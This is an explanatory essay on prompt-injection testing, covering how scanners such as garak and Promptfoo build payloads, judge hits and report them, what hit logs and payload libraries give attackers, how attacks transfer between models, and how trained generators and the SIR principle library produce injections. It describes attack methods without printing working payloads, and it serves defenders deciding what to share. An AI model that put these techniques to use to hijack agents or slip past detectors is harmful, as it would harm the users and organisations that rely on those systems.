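# Prompt-injection test reports and payload libraries as aids to attackers

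## What prompt-injection testing is and what it produces

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. Companies that run such software test for this weakness by sending their own chatbots, email assistants or coding agents hundreds or thousands of injection texts and recording which ones work. The tests produce a collection of attack texts and a report showing which of them succeeded against a particular system, and an attacker could use either.

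### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one. An application builds that sequence from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and whatever document, email or web page the request concerns. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the model enforces no boundary between the developer's words and the outside material, though developers treat its reply as if it did. His example is a recruiter's program that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the file, [INJECTED INSTRUCTION], telling the model to approve the application. The model receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's line as parts of the same text, and it may act on either.

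David C's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database engine separately, so the engine never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from outside text. David C grants that developers can make injection harder by putting outside text between tags or training the model to rank their instructions above anything in a document. But he thinks there is a good chance that no defence will ever stop prompt injection as reliably as parameterised queries stop SQL injection.

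What the model can do is among the most important facts about a working injection. If the model can only write text, a successful injection corrupts that text, and an unsuitable job candidate might get an interview, for example. But many applications now let the model call tools, so its output can also send an email, query a database or run code. To estimate the possible damage, David C suggests imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. He also cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have only that stranger's privileges.

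### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in material that the model will read later, and so doesn't need access to the application. McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu (2025) make the same distinction in *Prompt Injection 2.0*, and list web pages, documents, databases and the replies of other programs as carriers. A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, but is usually the victim in an indirect injection.

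Not everyone makes this distinction. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* counts a chatbot ignoring its guardrails and saying forbidden things as prompt injection. Test collections blur the distinction further. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*, the manual for a widely used testing tool, labels two datasets, BeaverTails and HarmBench, as prompt-injection tests, although researchers know both mainly as collections of harmful requests for checking whether a model refuses. The list of tests in NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, another such tool, includes injections hidden by text encoding, jailbreak personas, and checks on whether a model recommends software packages that do not exist. One garak module for injections buried in documents also covers what the garak developers call "latent jailbreak".

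Because of this mixing, a collection advertised as holding two hundred attacks may contain very few that could hijack an email assistant. Whoever decides who may see the collection will have to open it and sort its entries.

### One test run, from target to report

garak is a scanner, a program that sends many payloads to a target and records which ones succeed. A payload is the exact text used in an injection attempt. The part of a scanner that sends one kind of attack is a probe, and the part that judges whether the reply shows success is a detector. As the garak developers lay out a typical run, the program takes the name of a target, selects probes and detectors, opens a connection to the model, sends the prompts and passes the replies on for evaluation.

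The tester first chooses a target. *Prompt injection*, a page in garak's user guide, gives an example using GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that runs on a laptop. A company would more often test its own finished application, giving the scanner an access key and the address where the application accepts requests. Promptfoo also has a field for the application's purpose, which it uses when generating attacks.

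Next come the payloads, which the scanner can draw from stock or generate. Much of the stock consists of templates. For injections buried in documents, the garak developers use one with slots for the user's task, the surrounding text, optional separators, the injected instruction, and a harmless string that the model should repeat if the attack works. One set hides its injections among facts about the Eiffel Tower. It has three tasks, two injected instructions, four pairs of separators and five strings, which multiply out to 120 prompts before anyone varies the surrounding text. A short file of parts can therefore hold a great many attacks. (In garak's *payloads* the developers use the word "payload" more narrowly, for the item inserted into a prompt. They keep these items in separate files so that testers can swap them, and a tester's own files take precedence over the ones that come with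 the program.)

Some tools generate new attacks. Promptfoo has a language model write attacks to suit the target's stated purpose, five per category unless the tester asks for more, and then applies "strategies" for delivering them. *Augustus* (2026), a scanner from the security company Praetorian, can carry out an attack over several turns of conversation. One model writes the attacker's messages, the target replies, and a third model scores the progress. Most of these multi-turn attacks run for ten turns by default.

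The scanner then sends each prompt, usually several times, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. According to NVIDIA, garak's default is ten replies per prompt, but the sample settings in NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* use three.

Judging the replies is the least reliable step. In the GPT-2 example, the detector searches for one exact string. Three probes produced 1,000 replies in total, and about one in five replies to the most successful probe contained the string. Some of these matches may not be successful injections. In the successful attempt reprinted in the garak guide, GPT-2 repeats the injected command as well as the string, down to the dashes around it. The guide presents this as the model abandoning its task to follow the injection, but it could just as well be a weak model echoing its input, and the detector cannot distinguish the two. Where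 success has no fixed wording, scanners often use a second language model as the judge, and Promptfoo lets testers supply example verdicts to guide the judge.

A baseline also helps. Garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* proposes first checking whether the target shows the unwanted behaviour on a plain request. If it does, the behaviour can't be attributed to the payload. The developers still called the feature experimental and incomplete in July 2026.

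In the last step, reporting, garak prints a failure rate for each probe, writes every attempt to a file, and puts the attempts judged successful into a separate file, the hit log. The attack success rate is the share of attempts judged successful, and it applies only to the target, payloads and detector used in the test. It doesn't measure what researchers call transfer, the extent to which a payload that works on one system also works on another. Newer models are not always safer against these attacks. In an old comparison that NVIDIA keeps on the project page, only two of the text encodings worked against the early model text-babbage-001, while many more worked against ChatGPT, probably because a model has to be able to decode an instruction before it can follow it.

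### The products and the main tools

Prompt-injection testing involves three products. A payload library is a collection of payloads, or of templates that produce them, kept for repeated testing. An attack generator is a program that writes new payloads for a target the user describes. Most scanners contain some of each, and anyone can download them. The third product, the scan report, exists only after someone runs a scanner against a particular system.

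Four open-source tools come up most often, and three of them belong to companies that build models themselves.

| Tool | Owner | Recent version | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA, with outside contributors | 0.15.0 (June 2026) | 160+ probes, by Praetorian's count |
| promptfoo | OpenAI | project page of April 2026 | 119 plugins and 36 strategies, by Praetorian's count |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | 1.1.0 (October 2026) | framework for building and running attacks on text and multimodal models |
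| Augustus | Praetorian | 0.14.8 (July 2026, since superseded) | 210+ probes and 90+ detectors, by its own count |

The counts should be read with caution because Praetorian published them in a comparison meant to recommend its own product, and because the units differ. A garak probe may send one prompt or hundreds, while a Promptfoo plugin writes new prompts on demand. The counts also overlap because the same famous jailbreaks appear in several of the tools, and one Promptfoo plugin takes its prompts from a public collection on the code-sharing site GitHub.

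OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy Promptfoo, the company behind the tool. By April, the Promptfoo project page described the tool as part of OpenAI and still open source under the permissive MIT licence. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers have used it to date and 130,000 are active each month. These are the company's own figures, but even a fraction of that use would make the tool ordinary developer software.

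Microsoft released its *Python Risk Identification Tool for generative AI (PyRIT)* in February 2024 for security professionals and machine-learning engineers (Microsoft, 2024), and the tool has since passed version 1.0. In *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tried it against threats specific to AI agents, including tool misuse and the planting of false memories.

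### Dual use

NVIDIA compares garak to two programs security people already know, nmap and Metasploit. nmap scans a network and lists its machines and the services they offer. Metasploit holds a stock of ready-made exploits (working attacks on known flaws) and runs them against a chosen machine. Defenders and intruders both use these programs every day. A tool is dual-use in this sense when the same unmodified copy serves either side and only the user's permission and purpose differ. The stated aim of garak is to "lift the LLM security poverty line", meaning to give basic testing to people who could not otherwise afford it. That aim is sincere and defensive, but garak would give an attacker the same capability.

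Metasploit is the better of the two comparisons. A network scanner can report an open port without entering through it, but an injection scanner carries out an injection to establish that it works. The test is harmless only because the payload's instruction is harmless, such as repeating a sentence. The garak developers now separate an attack's technique (how it reaches the model) from its intent (what it tries to make the model do), so that a tester can try one technique on many behaviours. This separation is also useful to an attacker, who could keep the technique and replace the intent. That will not always work, because a model that repeats a planted sentence may still refuse to forward someone's mail. A successful injection in a scan is therefore stronger evidence that the model can be injected than of what an attacker could make it do.

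Arguments over releasing such material are usually about marginal uplift, which is what an attacker gains from a publication beyond what was already available. Republishing a public template that four free tools already include gives almost no uplift, but publishing a new payload with the name of the product it works on could give a lot. Gated access is an option between publishing to everyone and publishing nothing, in which the holder releases material only to people it has identified, vetted or bound by terms.

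### Patching a bug and hardening a model

Replacing a faulty database query with a parameterised one stops every SQL injection through that query, including those nobody has thought of yet. Prompt injection seldom has such a fix. A developer can filter out lists of known phrases, but David C warns against relying on them because an attacker can reword a phrase in endless ways.

In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect injection is not a problem that can be solved once. His team at Google catalogues each new attack. For an immediate threat, it can release a "point fix", such as a pattern that blocks a particular text, which takes effect faster than retraining a model. Meanwhile, a generator expands the attack into variants. The team uses some to retrain the classifiers that detect injections and holds others back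 to test the retrained classifiers. Google also trains the Gemini model itself to disregard instructions embedded in data, which Gavish calls model hardening. He reports that hardening has reduced the success rate of attacks but doesn't say by how much. The one percentage he gives, a 75% boost, concerns the generation of synthetic data and doesn't measure how many attacks still get through.

"Fixed" can mean that a filter now blocks one wording, though a paraphrase may still work. It can also mean that retraining has made a whole family of attacks less likely to succeed, though an attacker who makes many attempts may still get one through. Or the developer may have changed what the application can do, by requiring the user to confirm an action or by removing the model's access to a tool while it reads untrusted text. This comes closest to an ordinary patch, because the safeguard holds even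 when the model follows the injected instructions. The most ambitious designs build the whole application on that principle, which makes it somewhat less useful. McHugh and colleagues report that one of them, CaMeL, completed 77% of the tasks in a standard benchmark with security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

The distinction matters most for the timing of publication. In software security, the finder of a flaw customarily tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed date. This is called coordinated disclosure, and the period of silence is the embargo. The custom is based on the expectation that a fix makes the details much less dangerous, at least for those who install it. That holds reasonably well if the developer has removed the dangerous tool, but if the vendor has only filtered one wording, attackers can use the published payload as a tested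 starting point for the next one.

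## What a scan report tells an attacker

A garak scan produces three files, which garak's *Reporting* lists as a full report in JSONL (a text format with one record per line), a summary web page, and the hit log. A team that has to share one of them needs to know what each would give an attacker and what the person repairing the system must have.

### The full report and the summary

The full report, which includes failed attempts, grows as the scan runs. According to garak's *Reading the results*, a tester can open the file mid-scan to see what garak is doing and what it is set to do next. A record may contain just an unsent prompt, a prompt with the target's replies, or a prompt with the replies and the detectors' scores. An abandoned scan can therefore leave attack texts and replies that no detector has scored.

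NVIDIA's *Viewing Audit Job Results* includes a record with a well-known jailbreak persona as the prompt, five replies from the model, and an empty space for detector results. Anyone reading the replies can still see that two decline the persona and the other three go along with it to some degree.

The full report also contains totals for each pairing of a probe and a detector. In scans that separate an attack's technique from its intent, garak adds a table that scores each combination of the two. The table helps the people fixing the system find gaps in its defences, but an attacker could also use it to pick the technique most likely to get a particular behaviour out of that system.

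The web-page summary can still help an attacker, although it looks much safer to share. NVIDIA's sample has no prompts or replies, only grades for each probe, some of them relative to a set of 23 other models. It also prints the run's settings, which include the target model's name, the version of garak, the start time, the probes used, and file paths on the machine that ran the scan. If the summary shows a bad score for a probe, an attacker can download the same version of garak and run that probe alone. Leaving out the prompts therefore hides little unless the tester wrote the payloads privately.

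### The hit log, field by field

garak creates a hit log only if the scan produced at least one hit. DefectDojo, a program for tracking security findings, can import hit logs, and its manual lists the main fields.

| Field | Use to an attacker | Use to a repairer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Short description of the attack's purpose, handy for searching a long log | Sorting hits by the harm they could do |
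| Prompt | The text to send | Reproducing the failure, and retesting after a fix |
| Output | Evidence that the hit is real, and sometimes leaked material | Checking the hit and seeing how far the model went |
| Triggers | The string the detector looked for, often the harmless part to swap out | Seeing why the detector counted the reply |
| Score | A rough ranking of hits | A rough order of priority |
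| Probe | The attack's family, and so where to find more like it | The family to defend against, beyond this one wording |
| Detector | A hint of how far to trust the hit | The judge to check if the hit looks wrong |
| Target (garak's term is "generator") | Which system to attack | Which system to repair |

A garak score is less informative than it looks, because many of the tool's detectors search for words or strings and give 1.0 to any match. As a result, most hits come out as severe when DefectDojo converts the scores into severity ratings.

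Most of the danger comes from having the prompt and the target in the same record. A prompt with no named target is one more entry for a payload library. If the record names the target but omits the prompt, an attacker has only a claim that the system has a certain kind of weakness. An executive can use that claim to decide whether to delay a launch, but an engineer needs the prompt to reproduce the failure, so the engineer's version of the report has to include it.

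NVIDIA's sample hit also includes an identifier for the attempt and the number of replies requested per prompt. With these two fields, a reader can calculate a payload's success rate under one detector by dividing its hits by the number of replies. By the end of 2024 NVIDIA was supplying a basic script with garak that lists the probes and prompts with the most hits, so an attacker would not have to write one.

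Yet the same record can lack information needed for a repair. It names the model but doesn't describe the application around it, such as which filters were on or which tools the model could call. An engineer fixing an email assistant would want to know whether the injection made it send an email or only write about sending one. They would also want the failed attempts, because comparing a wording that failed with one that worked can show what a filter catches. garak's *attempt*, the reference page for these records, shows that each one can hold the whole conversation for every reply, along with free-form notes. The full report includes these conversations and notes, so repair teams tend to ask for it, but it also gives an attacker more information.

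### Exports for practitioners and executives

Palo Alto Networks' manual page *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* describes a commercial scanner that exports each scan in two formats. The CSV spreadsheet is for security practitioners and includes every iteration of every attack. The PDF is for executives and opens with a summary of the scan's settings and the main risks, followed by charts.

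But the PDF also has a section on successful attacks, and the manual's note on multilingual scans shows that this section includes prompts and responses. The formats differ mainly in volume and layout. Someone who forwards the PDF to a board as "the summary" may also be sending working payloads.

This matters more when customers supply their own attacks. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Custom Prompt Sets Report* describes the same two exports, and the PDF again has a section on successful attacks. Anyone with the product may have access to the stock attacks, but a customer may have written prompts around the internal workings of one application, and an attacker couldn't get those prompts anywhere else.

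Both exports of an attack-library scan also include corrections. When a tester overrules the automatic verdict on an attack, the file records the original verdict, the new one, who changed it and when. The people fixing the system need this so they don't chase hits that a colleague has already dismissed. An attacker who gets the file can skip those hits too, and also learns the name of someone on the security team.

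### How many tries a hit log saves

Suppose a public payload library has 1,000 payloads, of which 12 always work against a certain assistant and the rest never do. An attacker who doesn't know which ones work tries them in random order.

An attacker who tries the 1,000 payloads in random order needs 77 tries on average to find one that works, while an attacker with the hit log needs one. The 12 working payloads divide the 988 failing ones into 13 groups, made up of those tried before the first success, those between each success and the next, and those after the last. In a random order all 13 groups have the same average size, 988/13 = 76, so the first success comes after 76 failures on average. For *N* payloads of which *K* work, the average number of tries to the first success is (*N* + 1)/(*K* + 1), here 1,001/13 = 77.

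The number of tries needed varies widely around the average. About half of such attackers would succeed within 56 tries, and about one in twenty would still not have succeeded after 220.

The hit log is most valuable against systems that an attacker cannot test quietly. If the attacker can open an account with the assistant, a scanner will send all 1,000 payloads automatically, and skipping 76 tries saves little more than computer time. If each try means sending an email to an employee and hoping that the employee's assistant reads it, somebody may well notice 77 tries. Suppose the defenders have a 1% chance of spotting each attempt, independently of the others. Their chance of spotting at least one of 77 attempts is about 54%, compared with 1% for a single attempt.

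### Repeated tries and hit@k

Most real payloads work on some attempts and fail on others. The usual attack success rate pools the replies to all the prompts. garak's developers think this rate understates the risk, because an attacker can retry and needs only one success.

They now also report hit@k, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* tries with the same prompt succeeds, averaged over all prompts. The formula comes from research on code-writing models, where the question was whether at least one of *k* generated programs works. If the scanner has *n* replies to a prompt and *c* of them are hits, then

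hit@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items out of *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The bottom of the fraction counts every way to pick *k* of the replies. The top counts the picks that contain no hit. Subtracting the fraction from 1 leaves the share of picks with at least one.

If one of five replies to a prompt is a hit, hit@1 is 0.2, because four of the five possible picks miss. For *k* = 3, four of the ten possible picks miss, so hit@3 is 0.6. For *k* = 5, the only possible pick is all five replies, so hit@5 is 1.0. The pooled rate for this prompt is 20% for every *k*.

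The pooled rate can also make two different systems look alike. For example, a scanner might send 100 prompts to each of two assistants, five times per prompt, and get 100 hits in 500 replies from both. All of assistant A's hits came from 20 prompts that worked every time, while every prompt worked once in five tries against assistant B. Both have a pooled rate of 20%, but hit@5 is 0.2 for A and 1.0 for B. An attacker who picks a prompt at random and repeats it five times would be far more likely to succeed against B.

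That changes if the attacker has the hit logs. The log for A identifies 20 prompts that worked on every try, while no prompt in B's log worked more than one time in five. Because hit@k averages over all the prompts, it describes a persistent attacker without inside information. To judge how damaging a leaked log would be, the owner should look at its most reliable payloads.

Five replies also give only a rough estimate of how often a prompt works. When *k* equals the number of replies collected, hit@k for a single prompt is 1 if any reply was a hit and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 after one hit in five doesn't mean that the next five tries will include a success. If the prompt's true success rate is 20%, five new tries will all fail about a third of the time. The true rate could also be far from 20%, since one hit in five is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with any rate from about 0.5%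 to 72%. A prompt that works one time in ten will fail five times in a row 59% of the time, so it will usually look harmless in a scan with five replies per prompt.

Averages over many prompts vary less than results for single prompts. garak adds confidence intervals to the pooled rate once there are at least 30 results. Those results could come from six prompts with five replies each, so the interval applies to the whole probe, not to any one payload. It also assumes the detector makes no mistakes, unless someone has measured its error rates.

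### How often the detector is wrong

Detectors make many mistakes. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) ran garak, PyRIT and two other scanners against four models and checked more than a thousand replies by hand. The largest margin of error was garak's, at 26% for one group of attacks on one model. They equate this with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. Garak's margins ran from 11% to 17% for jailbreaks and were close to zero for one small group of attacks.

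Some of the errors were trivial. One garak detector missed a success because the response lacked a colon after a persona's name. Another scanner's detector treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal in a response that promised unethical behavior.

Those tests used 2024 versions, but a newer study from the same research group at Fujitsu suggests that the problem has persisted. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) used garak 0.13.2, in which 82% of the detectors still follow fixed rules, and collected about 23,000 pairs of prompts and replies from three models. They had garak's detectors and a general-purpose language model judge the same replies. The judgments differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six categories. They differed on 97% of replies in one category, which covers attempts to get a model to support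 misleading claims.

Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge was wrong, so Erez and colleagues used another language model to decide. It rated garak's detectors as correct 72% of the time and the researchers' improved method as correct 89% of the time. Human checks supported the model's decisions, but the 72% is still mostly one model's assessment of a set of rules. The 72% and the 37% from 2024 also don't show a trend, because the first is an average accuracy and the second is a worst-case error.

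Replacing rules with language models introduces other errors. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* defines precision as the share of reported hits that are real, and recall as the share of real hits that the detector reports. The garak developers have so far measured both for only some of their detectors. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges with human majority votes on 596 replies. A purpose-built classifier found nearly all the real successes (recall 0.974), but about one in six of its reported hits was false (precision 0.835). Three general chat models acting as judges had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.65 down to 0.06, which means the weakest missed 94% of the successes.

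Hit@k becomes less reliable as k grows, because each retry is another chance for a false hit. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, it will report at least one false hit for about 10% of harmless prompts after five replies, and for about 87% after a hundred. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) documents this effect in an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, where many of the apparent successes were the judge's errors. The study's four judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced sample of replies, but the sample was a hard one because it contained only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful.

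Sometimes the detector works as designed but the definition of success is loose. By default, Strands Agents, a software kit for building and testing AI agents, counts an attack as a breach if the agent engaged with it or leaked part of what the attacker wanted. Its developers chose this low threshold to reveal near misses, and they suggest a higher one for counting only substantial compromise.

False hits make a leaked report only slightly less useful to attackers. An attacker who acts on one wastes a single try, and can often avoid even that by reading the model's reply in the log. For example, the sample hit in NVIDIA's manual has a score of 1.0, but a reader would discard it in seconds because the model's reply politely declines the persona and offers ordinary help.

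Even an attacker who never reads the replies keeps most of the log's advantage. If the hit log for the invented library has 36 false hits mixed in with the 12 real ones, an attacker who tries the 48 in random order needs (48 + 1)/(12 + 1), or about 3.8, tries on average to find one that works. Without the log, the average is 77.

Missed hits are more serious for whoever stores the full report, because the file still contains them, marked as failures. An attacker with a better judge, or with patience, could search these attempts and find working payloads that the owner believes are harmless. So it isn't safe to remove the recorded hits and share the rest. The defender also suffers most of the ordinary harm from bad detection, either spending days on false hits or launching a product with weaknesses that the scan triggered but didn't recognise.

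### Model updates and delivery routes

A hit log describes a system as it was on the day of the scan. Companies often update or withdraw their models without notice, which is one reason *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models. An application's developer may also have changed its filters or instructions since the scan. Some attacks in an old log will therefore no longer work.

But old logs lose value slowly. Suppose an update stops 9 of the 12 working payloads in the invented library and changes nothing else. An attacker with the old log will find one of the remaining three after 3.25 tries on average. An attacker without it now needs about 250. The update has made both attacks harder, and the gap between them has grown. Expiry protects the owner only if the update stops all or nearly all of the logged payloads, which the owner can check by running them again. (Whether they would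 work on a different model is a separate question, which matters more for payload libraries.)

The need for a delivery route is a stronger limit. A scanner normally sends its text straight to the application, but an attacker targeting someone else's assistant has to plant the text where the assistant will read it. Quarkslab's *From prompt to pwned* describes a security company's audit of a health chatbot. The testers got the model to include code in its reply, and the browser ran it, but only in their own conversation. To reach other users, they had to exploit further misconfigurations they found in the same audit.

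A full audit report often contains such a route, because finding one is part of the audit, while a scanner's hit log seldom does. The audit report is therefore more dangerous, even if it contains one payload and the log contains hundreds.

### A client test that Quarkslab made public

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026), Quarkslab's later account of another client test, shows what a written narrative adds to a log. The testers made more than two hundred attempts to attack a customer-support assistant. The first 129 all asked the assistant, in one disguise or another, to reveal something about itself, and all failed. The testers then stopped asking for information and began dictating the format of the answer. Their first try at this also failed, but attempt 131 produced a leak.

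By the end they had extracted the assistant's internal structure, the tools it could call, the output of its safety classifier, and internal procedures written for support staff. They never obtained the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions.

A hit log would have recorded attempt 131 and the later successes. El Yadini also lists in a table the types of technique that failed, and explains that one worked because the assistant's guardrail, written into its system prompt, examined the question and not the answer. That explanation is more useful than the payload to someone fixing the assistant. El Yadini concludes that filtering the assistant's output is the only fix that holds, and someone with a similar assistant can act on this without seeing the original attack. An attacker learns just as much from the account. They can skip the 130 failed attempts and look elsewhere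 for a marker in the replies that showed which software framework the client had used. The table of failures is less reliable, since a technique that failed on this assistant could succeed on another.

Quarkslab withheld the client's name and demonstrated the attack on an imitation rather than on the unreleased version of the client's system. The testers built the imitation as a support assistant for a fictional health insurer. They didn't know which model the client used, so they chose one. El Yadini warns that the imitation is simpler than the real target and doesn't reproduce the success rates of the original test.

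The article separates the prompt from the target, which a hit log cannot do. It gives readers a complete demonstration of the technique without revealing whom it worked against or how often. This protects the client well but barely protects other companies, because an attacker who has read the article can now target any assistant with the same weakness. The main benefit to those companies is that their own engineers can read it too.

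## What a payload library gives attackers and defenders

Most payload libraries don't name a target, so an attacker gets only texts to try and can't learn which texts will work on which systems. How much those texts help (the library's marginal uplift) depends on what the attacker could already get for free.

### The tries a new payload saves

The invented library of 1,000 public payloads contained 12 that worked against a certain assistant, and an attacker trying them in random order needed 77 tries on average to find one that worked. Suppose someone publishes a new payload that has a probability *p* of working on that assistant. An attacker who tries it first, and uses the library if it fails, needs 1 + 77(1 − *p*) tries on average. The new payload saves an average of 77*p* − 1 tries, or 37.5 if *p* is one half.

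The figure of 77 reflects how well the attacker's existing payloads work. If 120 of the 1,000 public payloads worked, the attacker would need 8.3 tries without the new one, and adding it would save about three. If none of them worked, the new payload would raise the attacker's chance of success from zero to *p*. A new payload therefore helps an attacker most against well-defended systems, provided it works on them, and least against weak systems that many old payloads would break.

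### Transfer between models and applications

A library's user will mostly be attacking systems on which nobody has tried its contents, so *p* depends largely on how well attacks transfer between models. The best recent measurements come from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents with indirect injections. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) replayed the winning attacks on the other models. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but worked 25–64% of the time on other vulnerable models.

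An attack that succeeds once against a model doesn't always succeed again on the same model. The rerun success rate for the Claude and GPT families was 50% or more, which makes the 44–81% range look even higher.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same asymmetry in agents that browse the web. Of the tasks on which an injection hijacked GPT-5 (got it to do the attacker's task), other models were also hijacked on an average of 82.5%. For DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model, the average was 39.1%.

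Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack which overcomes strong safety training exploits a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. A more mundane possibility is that models differ mainly in how strong an attack they can withstand, so an attack that beats the most robust model will beat most of the others too, whatever weakness it exploits. Under either explanation, a library's owner can estimate an entry's danger from the most robust system it has beaten, but not reliably from the number of weak systems it has beaten.

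The application around the model also affects transfer. *QueryIPI* (2025) tested one malicious tool description (the text that describes a tool to an agent) on five simulated coding agents, each running on three models. The attack succeeded 26% of the time on average, compared with 10% for an earlier attack. On the coding agent Cline with GPT-5, it succeeded 95% of the time. Copilot joins all its tool descriptions into one unstructured line, and according to the paper, this left the attack tuned to the quirks of the model used to write it. An attacker who knows only which model a product uses would have a poor estimate of *p*.

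### Changing the goal

Test payloads usually ask for something harmless, so an attacker has to substitute their own goal. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) treat changing the goal as a separate problem from keeping the same goal for a different user. They optimised attack strings on five banking tasks, with at most 260 queries to the model for each string. They then tested the strings on all 16 user tasks in the banking set with one fixed goal, and on eight new combinations of user task and goal from banking, travel, office work and the chat program Slack. In both tests, the strings compared well with those from RL-Hammer, a tool designed to produce transferable attacks.

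An attack can still lose some reliability when it is reused on a different model or task. *SkillJect* (2026) plants injections in "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a type of job. The poisoned skills kept some of their effect on other models, including the relatively resistant Claude Sonnet 4.6, but succeeded less often when the user asked for a different task from the one the attack was written for. The paper attributes most of the transfer to how the attack fits into an ordinary workflow, so the exact wording seems to matter less. A library that stores attacks as templates with an empty slot for the goal gives attackers that reusable part directly.

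### How payloads age

Payloads tend to lose force as developers release new models. *JailMeter* (2026) re-ran 11 jailbreak methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families and found lower success rates on the newer ones. (Some small models also had low rates, but because they couldn't follow the jailbreak's complicated instructions.)

The success rate of a known injection can drop quickly. In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) included a standard hand-written template in their tests of agents that operate a computer. It succeeded in 8 of 50 cases on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in 2 of 50 on Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, and in none on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, also released in May. Gemini differs from Opus 4.6 in developer as well as release date, but the two Claude models came from the same company, three months apart.

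Payloads do not always expire. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that the newest of three Anthropic models was the least robust to jailbreaks. A single persuasive message with no follow-up succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.63% of the time against its successor, Fable 5.1. Testers who had dropped such messages as obsolete would have missed this eighteenfold increase. Old models also stay in service, often in small products that nobody maintains.

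### Fixed texts, trained generators and written principles

A fixed text is the easiest entry to block. A generator can write a new injection for each target, and some recent generators work where fixed texts fail completely. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained language models to write injections, first against an easy target, GPT-5-nano, and then against the stronger GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. The training used only one set of tasks, about GitHub, but the trained attackers also succeeded on AgentDojo, a widely used test bed with 97 everyday agent tasks and 629 injection cases. A fixed attack text and the same attacker model without the training failed there against both targets.

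That last result matters when deciding what to withhold. Free scanners already ask ordinary language models to write attacks, but an ordinary model had no success against these two targets. The added capability came from the training, so it would pass to anyone who obtained the trained weights (the numbers that make up the model) or who had the code and enough computing power to repeat the training.

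SIR, by contrast, generates injections without any training. It keeps a library of attack principles, each a short plain-English description of a way to make an injection more convincing. An attacker model, Grok-4.3, typically picks two to four principles and uses them to write a forum comment suited to the user's task and the attacker's goal. The agent reads the comment while working on the user's task. SIR then inspects the files, services and permissions on the machine, and counts a success only if the agent has completed both the attacker's task and the user's. After a failure, the attacker model examines the agent's actions, guesses which defence stopped the attack and writes a new principle for getting past it.

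With up to ten attempts per case, SIR succeeded in 54% of the 50 cases on Opus 4.6, 24% on Opus 4.8 and 28% on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Xiong and colleagues also tested whether the principles work against models other than the one they were developed on. They took two that SIR had written while attacking Opus 4.6 and added each separately to the starting set of 11, with no further learning. On Opus 4.8, successes rose from 5 cases in 50 to 8 with the first principle and 7 with the second. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, they rose from 4 to 9 and 6, respectively. These gains are small enough to be partly luck, though successes rose in all four tests.

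The evidence for reuse on new tasks is firmer. The researchers froze the whole library and tested it on 50 cases built around a type of task new to SIR, with one attempt at each. The discovered principles raised the number of successes from 14 to 24 on Opus 4.6, from 6 to 10 on Opus 4.8 and from 3 to 13 on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The total across the three models rose from 23 to 47 out of 150.

SIR learned its principles with more information than most real attackers would have, since it had access to the agent's actions and to whether each attack met its goal. But someone who obtains the finished principles doesn't need that access. A page of well-chosen advice may therefore be more dangerous than a file of several thousand payloads, and a review that looks only for working attack texts would miss it.

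### Injections found on the public web

All of these results come from researchers' own tests. There is less evidence on what real attackers do, and most of it comes from searching web pages.

In April 2026 Google reported on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. The team first looked for familiar injection phrases, but most of the matches were teaching material about prompt injection, so they had Gemini sort the pages by intent and then checked the results by hand. The remaining injections were mainly pranks, attempts to get AI assistants to recommend a business, notes to guide AI summaries, and text meant to drive AI agents away. A small number tried to steal data or delete files, and most of these looked like experiments by individual site owners.

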